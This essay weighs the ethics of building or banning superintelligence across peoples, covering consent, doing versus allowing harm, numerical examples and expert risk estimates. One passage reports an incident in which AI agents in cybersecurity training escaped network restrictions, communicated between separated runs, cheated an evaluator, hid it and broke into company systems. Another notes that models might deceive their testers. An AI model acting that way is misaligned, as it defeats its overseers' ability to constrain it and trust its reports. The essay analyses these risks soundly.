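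Rawls argues against utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the greatest total benefit, because he thinks no people would accept, as a basic principle, that benefits to another people can outweigh hardships imposed on itself. A builder therefore could not justify endangering an objecting people by adding up the lives that superintelligence would save elsewhere. But the country with few doctors could object similarly to a ban that mainly protected richer and healthier peoples. Its objection would depend on whether the ban imposes a hardship or only withholds a benefit.

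Rawls's method suggests some answers, though he did not discuss superintelligence. A representative who did not know whether she spoke for the United States or Tuvalu would probably not let the strongest country decide alone. She would also be wary of a ban that only the two governments running it could end. She might accept a council in which large countries had more influence, because Rawls allows unequal roles in international organisations when they serve ends that all the peoples share.

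Rawls designed these rules for peoples with reasonably just or decent governments. They give less guidance on how to treat a reckless dictatorship, and very little on peoples without a government of their own.

### Being locked out by the first builder

Other peoples could lose their independence even if a superintelligence worked exactly as its builder intended. A rival system would be the main threat to the first builder's position, and perhaps to its safety, so the builder would have a strong reason to prevent one. The builder might also be better able to do so than any state has ever been. Other countries might receive medicines and money in return for not competing, but they could never build a superintelligence of their own.

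The nuclear powers have likewise tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. But a country without nuclear weapons can still invent other things, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence could extend to most new inventions. Everyone else would have to rely on the builder's promises. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia pledged in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it anyway.

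This argument assumes that a builder can control a superintelligence, which many supporters of a ban doubt. It also assumes that the builder's lead is long enough to shut everyone else out. The leading developers may be only months apart, so two or three could succeed at about the same time. That would prevent a monopoly, but most countries would then depend on a few owners instead of one.

The builder could also choose to be generous, and the American offer to share the benefits of AI with allies and partners suggests that some countries would do well. But a country that receives cures at another government's discretion could lose them by voting against that government at the UN. A people might therefore oppose the project even if it thought superintelligence was safe and wanted the cures, because it also wanted some control over their supply.

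### A ban that protects those ahead

A ban could shut countries out as well. If the leading states agreed to stop now, they would still have the best models, most of the advanced chips and the engineers who can use them. A limit on training runs would then keep other countries from catching up, even if its terms were the same for everyone.

Some governments in developing countries have worried about such limits. Pakistan told the UN in September 2026 that it supported pacing the most advanced AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). At the same session, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. South Korea, a rich country, proposed a Global AI Hub to keep any country from missing out on AI's basic benefits.

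Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader demand among developing countries for a greater role in shaping the rules. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, had similarly called for AI governance that reduces risks and meets the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South. A year later, in Shanghai, Guterres warned that AI could widen global inequality if countries failed to cooperate, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

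These statements were all about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how the same governments would vote on a superintelligence ban. Pakistan's is the most useful, because Pakistan accepts a limit and objects only to letting a few countries control access.

Campaigners have asked for more than participation in decisions about AI. The *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), made with the Global South Alliance, calls for a rights-based approach to AI led by the Global South. Both are civil society groups and do not speak for governments.

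The leading states would have to give something up to answer the charge of gatekeeping. They could place their own largest computing clusters under international control before asking anything of others, and give every country access to narrower AI systems for medicine and farming. Who had the power to end the ban would matter just as much. If lifting it required both the United States and China to agree, either could prolong it for everyone else for as long as that served its own interests.

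Countries would probably find it easier to escape a ban on superintelligence than a lock-out by whoever built it first. Those that disliked the ban could bargain as a bloc, withhold minerals that chipmakers need or stop cooperating with inspectors. These methods might achieve nothing against the owner of a superintelligence.

### Peoples whose government signs for them

Article 1 applies to all peoples, but states make treaties. The Sámi, for example, live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. If those four states ratified a ban on superintelligence, it would apply in Sámi areas as elsewhere. Ratification would settle what the law required, who could inspect a data centre and what the penalties were. But, as with the Kurds, it could not give the four governments any moral right to speak for the Sámi that they did not already have.

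The non-interference model serves such peoples badly because, as Young points out, it lets majorities dominate the minorities within their borders. She therefore treats Indigenous peoples as the standard case of self-determination. They usually live dispersed among other groups, and almost none seek a separate state. But they want control over land and resources, and they generally expect public money for their institutions. In a debate about superintelligence, that money might have to pay for scientists who could advise them independently of the government and the developers.

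International law gives minorities some claim to be heard. According to Subedi, self-determination in the 1986 Declaration means at least that minorities may take part in designing and carrying out development policy. Subedi also cites a case in which the Endorois, a herding people in Kenya, used the right to development against their own government, which had evicted them from their land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. In a decision published in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated that right. It held that the government had to obtain the Endorois' consent, as well as consult them, for projects with a major impact on their territory.

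### Free, prior and informed consent

The Commission was applying the standard of free, prior and informed consent, which the UN General Assembly included in its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through those peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them.

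Free, prior and informed consent would be a very demanding standard for superintelligence. A people that faced sanctions if it refused would not be choosing freely. It would also have to decide before the training run began or the government signed the treaty. Nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, and the people might sensibly refuse for that reason alone.

Governments disagree about whether such a refusal is final. When the United States endorsed the 2007 Declaration in 2010, it said it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement. The Endorois decision is stricter, but it concerned projects on a people's own land, where a refusal is most effective. If the Sámi refused a data centre on their reindeer pastures, the developer would have to build it somewhere else. The Sámi would keep their pastures but face the same danger from whatever the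 developer trained at the new site.

The standard also covers only Indigenous peoples. The Kurds and the Catalans can appeal to Article 1 of the covenants, but no comparable text requires a government to seek their consent. The UN counts about 476 million Indigenous people in some 90 countries. Giving each Indigenous people a veto would bring back the problem that a single refusal could block the decision.

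A guaranteed hearing without a veto may be more realistic. In the Arctic Council, founded in 1996, eight states make the decisions, but they have to consult six Indigenous organisations, including the Saami Council, that take part in its meetings. A world body on superintelligence could hear stateless peoples in the same way, whatever their governments had signed. They would still have no vote and would depend on the states to keep the body running. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven Arctic states suspended their participation in the Council, so the Indigenous organisations lost much of their forum.

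## Whether blocking a benefit is as serious as imposing a risk

Much of the disagreement so far depends on whether losing a possible cure is as serious as facing a danger that someone else created. A defender of consent gives people a veto over risks to their lives but not over the loss of a benefit. Supporters of a ban similarly argue that building superintelligence would harm the peoples who objected, whereas a ban would only fail to benefit the peoples who wanted it. If they are right, peoples who object to building superintelligence have a much stronger complaint than peoples who object to a ban.

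The asymmetry has roots in ordinary morality. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard describes a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way he sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If he stops to help, the first two will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. In a second case, a boulder blocks the road, and he can get through only by pushing it onto the trapped man. Two people would still live and one would die, but pushing the boulder seems wrong.

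The philosopher Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate about such cases in 1967, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, people do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it. Foot thought that doing harm is usually harder to justify because a right against interference is stronger than a right to be helped.

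On this account, a developer whose superintelligence killed people abroad would have done harm, even if the catastrophe was unlikely, because the developer started the sequence of events that led to their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that a poisoner kills her victim even if there was a 20 per cent chance that the poison would fail. Patients who die during a ban, by contrast, die of diseases that the enforcers did not cause.

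The American philosopher Warren Quinn offered a deeper reason for the asymmetry. If others could kill a person whenever they gained more than he lost, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. A dissenting people could make the same argument about its members' lives. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why rights against harm in particular should come first, since giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also leave people some say.

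### Taking away the net

The asymmetry is most convincing when the people who withhold a benefit are keeping their own time or money. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not wrong the patients it would have saved. But an enforced ban stops other people from looking for a cure with their own computers and engineers. It is more like forcing a surgeon at gunpoint to stop operating. Even though the patient dies of his illness, hardly anyone would say the gunman merely failed to help.

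Foot's account has trouble with the gunman because it treats removing an obstacle to harm as allowing the harm. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) examines such cases. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a safety net that a firefighter has set up. McMahan thinks that an enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but that the firefighter only lets the jumper die if he moves the net to catch two other people. On McMahan's test, removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it provided it, and it either is not yet working or needs more effort from that person to keep working.

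This test separates measures that the draft treaties for a ban group together. A coalition that refuses to sell chips to a country is withholding something of its own, so it merely allows the deaths that follow. If it seizes chips that the country has already bought, or bombs a data centre there, it is taking away something that belongs to someone else. The claim that a ban only withholds a benefit is fairly convincing for export controls but not for air strikes.

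But superintelligence does not exist yet, so blocking it is more like stopping the firefighter on his way to the building. Some philosophers put cases like this in a third category. Matthew Hanser holds that preventing people from being saved is no worse in itself than letting them die, but that it becomes worse if the resources needed to save them did not belong to the person who intervened. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as an intermediate case, and think people should give up more to avoid it than to avoid allowing harm, and more still to avoid doing harm.

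According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm identifies two features that can make letting someone die easier to justify than killing. The victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, and the agent would otherwise suffer interference. An enforced ban lacks the first feature, because a patient waiting for a cure from his own country's laboratories was not relying on the coalition's help. It arguably has the second, since without the ban the coalition's own people would have to live with the danger. Enforcing a ban therefore seems worse than refusing to help, but easier to justify than blocking a cure that endangered nobody.

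The patients' need does not by itself entitle their country to endanger outsiders. In another of Kamm's cases, someone is driving five people to hospital for antivenom before poisonous snakes reach their town. A healthy person is blocking the road, and the five will die unless the driver runs him over. Running him over seems wrong, even though all six lives are at stake. A builder could answer that the driver would certainly kill the person in the road, whereas superintelligence might kill nobody.

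Other philosophers doubt that the distinction between doing and allowing matters at all. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. McMahan also found it hard to believe that how an agent contributes to a death could matter more than the whole life at stake. If they are right, deaths from a ban count as much as deaths from building. Quinn's reply to cases like Rachels's was that the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, so two unjustified acts can still be equally bad. The distinction could therefore still matter here, because both builders and enforcers claim to have a justification.

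### Three baselines for harm

To decide whether someone has been harmed, we need a baseline to compare the outcome with. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, discusses three: people's condition at some earlier moment, what would otherwise have happened, and what people would have had under just institutions.

The first baseline, people's present condition, favours a ban. Building superintelligence adds a new danger to the lives of people who objected, while a ban leaves patients with the diseases they have. Taken literally, though, this baseline would make a ban responsible for every patient whose health declined while it was in force. A defender of the ban has to use people's present prospects as the baseline instead. But if a project is close to success, a patient's prospects may already include a cure, and a ban would make those prospects worse.

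Bostrom denies that forgoing superintelligence is a "risk-free baseline", because disease and other dangers would continue. This is a good reason to count those dangers, but he needs the second baseline to show that a ban would cause them.

Compared with what would otherwise have happened, both sides do harm, because the project exposes objectors to a danger they would not have faced and the ban prevents some patients from receiving a cure in time. Kamm thinks this is the right baseline for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, except when something else would have caused the same outcome anyway.

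The exception matters when several countries are racing. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin called Sassan who shoots Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan clearly killed him. Similarly, a developer who caused a catastrophe could not claim to have harmed nobody just because a rival was about to cause one. A coalition that bombed a medical laboratory could not use that excuse either.

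The third baseline compares people's condition with what they are entitled to. The philosopher Thomas Pogge uses it to argue that rich countries harm the global poor, who are worse off than anyone would be if the global order were just. Patten illustrates one version with figures he does not consider realistic. If 18 million people die of poverty each year, and only 2 million would die under fair international rules, the existing rules cause 16 million of those deaths. Similarly, if a fair agreement would have delayed a cure by two years and the coalition's ban delays it by ten, the extra eight years count as harm.

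Patten objects that a demanding standard of justice makes it too easy to conclude that someone has been harmed. If justice requires that nobody fall needlessly below some minimum, then anyone who does has been harmed by definition. The same problem arises with superintelligence. A builder can say that sick people are entitled to any cure their own country can make, and an objector can say that people are entitled to live without a danger they refused. Calling either loss a harm only restates the entitlement that the other side disputes.

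| Baseline | Does building harm objectors? | Does a ban harm those who wanted to build? |
|---|---|---|
| Present condition | Yes, it adds a new danger | No, unless a cure was already likely |
| What would otherwise have happened | Yes, though the test fails if a rival would have built anyway | Yes, if they would have received a cure |
| What people are entitled to | Yes, if they may refuse such a danger | Yes, if they may use whatever cures they can make |

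Wording can change the baseline without anyone noticing. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. Offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described that option as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent chose it. Likewise, "the ban gives up some medical benefits" and "the ban kills three million people" could describe the same policy.

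### Two invented countries

Suppose country A has 300 million people and country B has 100 million. B wants to build a superintelligence. A objects and would gain nothing from it. Building it carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in both countries. If it goes well, the superintelligence will save 3 million people in B who would otherwise die of disease. A ten-year ban would give researchers time to make superintelligence safe, but those 3 million people would die in the meantime. These figures are invented, and A and B both accept them, though real countries probably would not.

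One rule is to choose whichever policy has fewer expected deaths. Building exposes 400 million people to a 1 per cent risk of death, which is 4 million expected deaths. The ban results in 3 million deaths, so it is the better policy under this rule.

Another rule compares individual complaints. It draws on T. M. Scanlon's idea that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it, the same test that Oberdiek applied to risk. On a common interpretation, we compare objections one person at a time, so many small complaints cannot outweigh a bigger one. Each person in A could object to a 1 per cent risk of death. Each person in B would have a 3 per cent chance of dying under the ban and a 1 per cent chance if B builds, so building would reduce their risk by 2 percentage points. Each person in B has the larger complaint, so this rule favours building.

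A third answer is that people put at risk have a veto. If A refuses, B may not build superintelligence, however many lives it would save. B's patients have no veto over the ban because it puts them in no new danger.

What the harm principle, which Mill stated and Feinberg extended to risks, permits depends on the baseline we use to measure harm. If we start from people's present condition, only B is doing harm, and the principle permits a ban. If we compare each policy with what would otherwise have happened, A loses 3 million expected lives if B builds, and B loses a net 2 million under the ban. Both policies then do harm, and we cannot choose between them on the principle alone. To use the third baseline, we would first have to settle what each people is entitled to.

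| Rule | Against building | Against the ban | Result at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | 4 million | 3 million | Ban |
| Smallest individual complaint | 1 point for each person in A | 2 points for each person in B | Build |
| Veto for people put at risk | A refuses | None | No building |
| Harm principle | Harm to A | Harm to B on some baselines | Depends on the baseline |

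Let r be the risk that building kills everyone. The first two rules both favour building when r is below 0.75 per cent, and both favour the ban when r is above 1.5 per cent. Between the two figures, counting expected deaths favours the ban and comparing complaints favours building. The lower figure is where the expected death tolls are equal (400 million × r = 3 million), and the higher is where the individual complaints are equal (r = 3% − r).

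The rules disagree in that range because A has three times as many people as B, and only the first rule takes account of this. A's citizens could say that ignoring their numbers is absurd. B's citizens could answer that each of them has more to lose than anyone in A.

So far, we have treated a risk imposed on A as no worse than an equal chance of rescue denied to B. Someone who accepts the asymmetry could give the imposed risk more weight. If it counts k times as much, the complaints are equal when k × r = 3% − r, or r = 3% / (1 + k). At k = 2 the threshold falls to 1 per cent, so the complaints in the original example are equal. Anyone who thinks imposing a risk is more than twice as serious as blocking a rescue should therefore favour the ban. At k = 3 the threshold is 0.75 per cent, the same as when we count expected deaths.

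The result also depends on what people know about their own health. Suppose doctors could already name the 3 million people in B who would die. Each of them would face certain death under the ban and only a 1 per cent risk if B built. The other 97 million people in B would gain nothing, like everyone in A. The largest complaint against the ban would then be 99 points instead of 2, and the comparison would favour building at any risk below 50 per cent. At a risk of 49 per cent, building would cause 196 million expected deaths to save 3 million patients. Learning the patients' names hardly seems enough to justify this, so the comparison of complaints cannot be all that matters.

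Sharing the benefits would make a bigger difference than most adjustments to the risk. Suppose B could guarantee that A received the cures, and that they would also save 2 per cent of A's population, or 6 million people. Each person in A would then face a 1 per cent risk of death if B built and a 2 per cent risk if it did not. The ban would lead to 9 million deaths across A and B, compared with 4 million expected deaths from building. Both rules would favour building by a wide margin, and only A's veto could still prevent it.

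### Whether irreversibility breaks the tie

Because governments can lift a ban but cannot reverse extinction, a ban seems preferable when other considerations are evenly balanced. But lifting it would come too late for patients who had already died, so irreversibility favours a ban only if the survivors can use the extra time to make a better choice.

Suppose now that the risk in the example is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, which still averages 1 per cent, and that a year of tests would show which. Suppose also that the ban's 3 million deaths would be spread evenly over the ten years, so 300,000 people in B would die during the year of tests. If the risk turned out to be 0.1 per cent, B could then build, with 400,000 expected deaths. If it turned out to be 1.9 per cent, building would cause 7.6 million expected deaths, so it would be better to continue the ban and lose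 another 2.7 million people. Testing first would lead to 1.85 million deaths on average, compared with 4 million for building at once and 3 million for the full ban.

Testing first also does well when we compare individual complaints. It gives each person in A a 0.05 per cent risk of death and each person in B a 1.7 per cent risk. This leaves people in B 0.7 points worse off than if B built at once. Their complaint is smaller than A's complaint against building, which is 1 point, and B's complaint against the full ban, which is 2 points. The first two rules now agree, although A could still veto building at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

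Real tests would be much less informative. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. If A and B learned nothing from a year of research and the system became no safer, the year's only effect would be 300,000 deaths.

A ban also has to end for this argument to work. In the example, if B could never build safely and 300,000 people continued to die each year, after 13 years and four months those deaths would outnumber the deaths from building. Bostrom worries that a worldwide ban could become permanent, but also that if chips and algorithms had kept improving during the ban, lifting it could lead to more sudden and dangerous progress than a steady pace would have. The draft treaties' limits on chips and research would reduce this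 problem, but they would require a more powerful enforcing body.

### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

Extinction would also prevent anyone from being born afterwards. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad because it rules out future happiness, art and science, for example.

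The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Someone with an equivalence view would disagree, since the second war kills only a further 1 per cent of humanity.

Suppose that A and B contain the whole of humanity, and that the risk from building is only 0.1 per cent. Building then causes 400,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 3 million from the ban, so on an equivalence view the total favours building. On a further-loss view, we also count the loss of the future that extinction would destroy. The total then favours the ban if that loss is as bad as more than 2.6 billion deaths, because 2.6 billion plus the 400 million deaths from extinction is 3 billion, and 0.1 per cent of that is 3 million.

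Many people who hold further-loss views would put the loss far higher. Torres mentions Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. If each life that never begins counted as much as a death, a risk of about six in a billion would be enough to justify the ban. B's patients could fairly object to dying for the sake of people who may never exist.

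Comparing individual complaints leaves out people who would never exist, since they have no complaint. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that on Scanlon's theory extinction would not be wrong if it did no involuntary damage to the interests of people now alive. Counting the loss of future lives therefore strengthens the case for a ban if we add up everyone's gains and losses, but not if we compare individual complaints. Someone unsure which of these two rules to follow would still have to choose between them.

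People alive today could still object to extinction for reasons beyond their own deaths. Torres suggests that knowing humanity was about to end could cause a despair that other disasters do not, because nobody could take comfort in the world going on. This would matter only if people had some warning. A people may also care about the survival of its language and traditions, which it could lose even in a catastrophe that spared the rest of humanity.

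The size of the further loss also depends on what counts as humanity. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone and took our place might count as a continuation of humanity. That might reduce the further loss, but it would be unlikely to reassure the people of A, who would still be killed.

Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view but still wants strong measures against extinction, because killing more than eight billion people would be terrible enough to justify them. So an equivalence view doesn't commit anyone to building superintelligence. A further-loss view doesn't always support a ban either, because other dangers that superintelligence could remove might be more likely to end humanity during the delay than building it would be.

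## Who decides how large the danger is

Countries A and B both accepted that building carried a 1 per cent risk, so they only had to argue about values. Real governments do not agree on the figure, and even in that example a change of less than one percentage point could reverse the best policy. Two peoples with identical values could therefore favour opposite policies because they estimate the risk differently, and nobody has measured it.

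Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a model in which a moratorium serves a country's own interests once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough. A government that underestimates this harm will keep developing AI anyway.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025.

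Experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the kinds they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

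The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carried on as before. In the second, they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average estimates of the chance of catastrophe included these:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
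| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. Adding these figures up would be a mistake, because the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

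The estimates may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who tend to expect extreme outcomes more often than forecasters with good track records do. Some had volunteered, and all of them rated the dangers they worked on. About 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues also described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

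The averages also hide a lot of disagreement, which was greatest over how likely the worst outcomes were. Suppose 80 of 100 experts put a risk at 1 per cent and the other 20 put it at 50 per cent. The average is 10.8 per cent, more than ten times what most of the experts estimated.

### Catastrophe, extinction and superintelligence

A million deaths would be a disaster, but that is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population. Covid-19 killed several times as many people without bringing humanity close to extinction. A financial crash that killed nobody could also have met the study's definition of catastrophe. Anyone who cites the 21.5 per cent figure as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is misusing it.

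Estimates fall sharply when the definition is stricter. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with thresholds such as 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030. Estimates over longer periods are higher. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while forecasters with a good track record put it at about 0.4 per cent.

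The Delphi study did not ask about superintelligence either. Its experts judged whatever AI they expected to exist by 2030. Their answers are a good reason to regulate that AI, but the case for banning superintelligence depends on what would happen if somebody built it.

An older survey came closer to that question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that researchers surveyed 2,778 AI experts in 2023. According to Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, whereas many experts now expect this within a decade.

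### One incident and several explanations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions, so it is less open to the complaint that a few countries chose the experts. Its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, summarises the Hugging Face hack. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

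The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that the incident combined three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen, but it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable.

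The brief is therefore strong evidence about current systems and much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both accept all of those findings. Both could also accept the panel's earlier warning, reported in Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), that there was no guarantee against catastrophic harm, because almost nothing comes with such a guarantee.

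Critics disputed the panel's account of the incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected familiar remedies such as corporate liability. They also find the way the panel works opaque. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, had already argued that self-serving hype about the hack was leading regulators to the wrong fixes.

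If the critics are right, the incident is a better argument for suing careless companies than for a worldwide ban. But the two explanations are compatible, and the panel itself said basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried to hide their cheating.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even peoples that agreed on the probability of extinction could disagree about whether to accept it. Scott Aaronson, who hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers, proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. According to Häggström, Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

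Aaronson would have reason to halt AI development if he relied on the specialists in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk at 3 per cent, but he would let it continue if he relied on the forecasters, who put it at 0.4 per cent. A people that accepted a risk of only 0.1 per cent would want a halt on either estimate.

Häggström does not name a figure for himself, but he thinks the current risk is far above whatever he would accept. He also warns against applying the 2 per cent limit to each new model separately. If it is acceptable for GPT-5, a developer could say the same of GPT-6 and GPT-7, and rival companies could say it of their own models. Suppose each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk. The chance of surviving one release is 0.98, so the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

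1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>.

The probability of catastrophe is 18 per cent after 10 releases, 49.7 per cent after 34 and 50.7 per cent after 35, when it becomes more likely than not. Häggström speaks more loosely of "a few dozen releases".

The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that all advanced AI shares a fatal flaw, and otherwise none of it is dangerous. The total risk then stays at 2 per cent however many models companies release. Reality is probably somewhere in between. Surviving earlier releases is some evidence that the next one will be safe, but only weak evidence if it is far more capable.

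Aaronson's limit applies to AI development as a whole, so it works more like a budget. To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases within 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700. Somebody would also have to divide the budget among countries. If five countries each took an independent 2 per cent risk, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent, even though each could sincerely say it had respected the limit.

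### Acting on one's own estimate

Suppose one people puts the risk of death from its superintelligence project at 0.1 per cent, and another puts it at 20 per cent. Both are sincere and have capable scientists. The second people can't be expected to ignore what it regards as a one in five chance of death just because the builders mean well. The project may be dangerous even if the builders sincerely believe it is safe. But if the second people intervenes to stop the project, that people is also relying on its own estimate of the risk.

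Letting every country act on its own estimate would make mistakes likely, even if most countries judged well. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", under which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten countries can build a superintelligence that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe and building it. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent.

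The same calculation applies to enforcement. If ten countries may each bomb a project they consider too dangerous, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmless one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will bomb it. A people may reasonably rely on its own estimate of the danger when deciding what to do with its own money or chips, but it has a much weaker claim to rely on that estimate alone when endangering others, whether by building a superintelligence or by starting a war to stop one.

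### Deferring to the experts

Both peoples could avoid this by accepting what most experts believe. Governments already defer to experts on many technical questions, and an outside estimate would at least limit wishful thinking by builders and enforcers.

The experts disagree, and the rule used to combine their estimates can determine the result. The ordinary average of 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, five times Aaronson's limit. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is the square root of 0.001 × 0.2, or about 1.4 per cent, which is below the limit. Neither people would have much reason to accept a method that favoured the other.

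Experts also have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable. Nearly all governments accept that human activity is warming the planet, but they still argue about who should cut emissions and how fast. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Such a panel could usefully tell two peoples that one of their estimates was far outside the range experts considered plausible, but somebody else would still have to decide whether a 1 per cent risk was too much.

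### Putting the burden of proof on the builder

Another option is to require whoever creates the danger to show that it is small. Häggström thinks developers should have to show this convincingly before they deploy a model, and that so far they have failed to. Drug companies face a similar requirement, since a regulator can refuse to approve a new drug without proving that it is dangerous.

The Delphi study gives this some support. For most risks, the experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. If developers profit while others bear most of the danger, it seems fair to also require developers to produce the evidence.

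But the requirement might be impossible to meet. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. A clever enough model might also deceive its testers, so they can trust the results only if they already know it won't. If a developer had to rule out every such possibility, the burden of proof would amount to a permanent ban. A people that wanted superintelligence could fairly ask opponents to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them.

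Bombing a data centre creates a risk of war, so by the same principle the coalition should also have to show that its action is safe enough. The amount of proof required could also depend on the measure. A criminal court needs much stronger evidence to imprison someone than a regulator needs to refuse a licence. Likewise, a lack of proof that a project is safe might justify refusing to sell it chips, but an attack should require positive evidence that the project is dangerous.

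This is the most promising of the three answers, because it can guide a decision when nobody knows the probability. It still needs a judge other than the builder or the coalition. The UN panel would be more neutral than either, but it would need a different mandate.

### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle lowers the amount of evidence that regulators need before they act. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This seems to support a ban on superintelligence, because extinction would be serious and irreversible, and waiting for certainty could mean acting too late.

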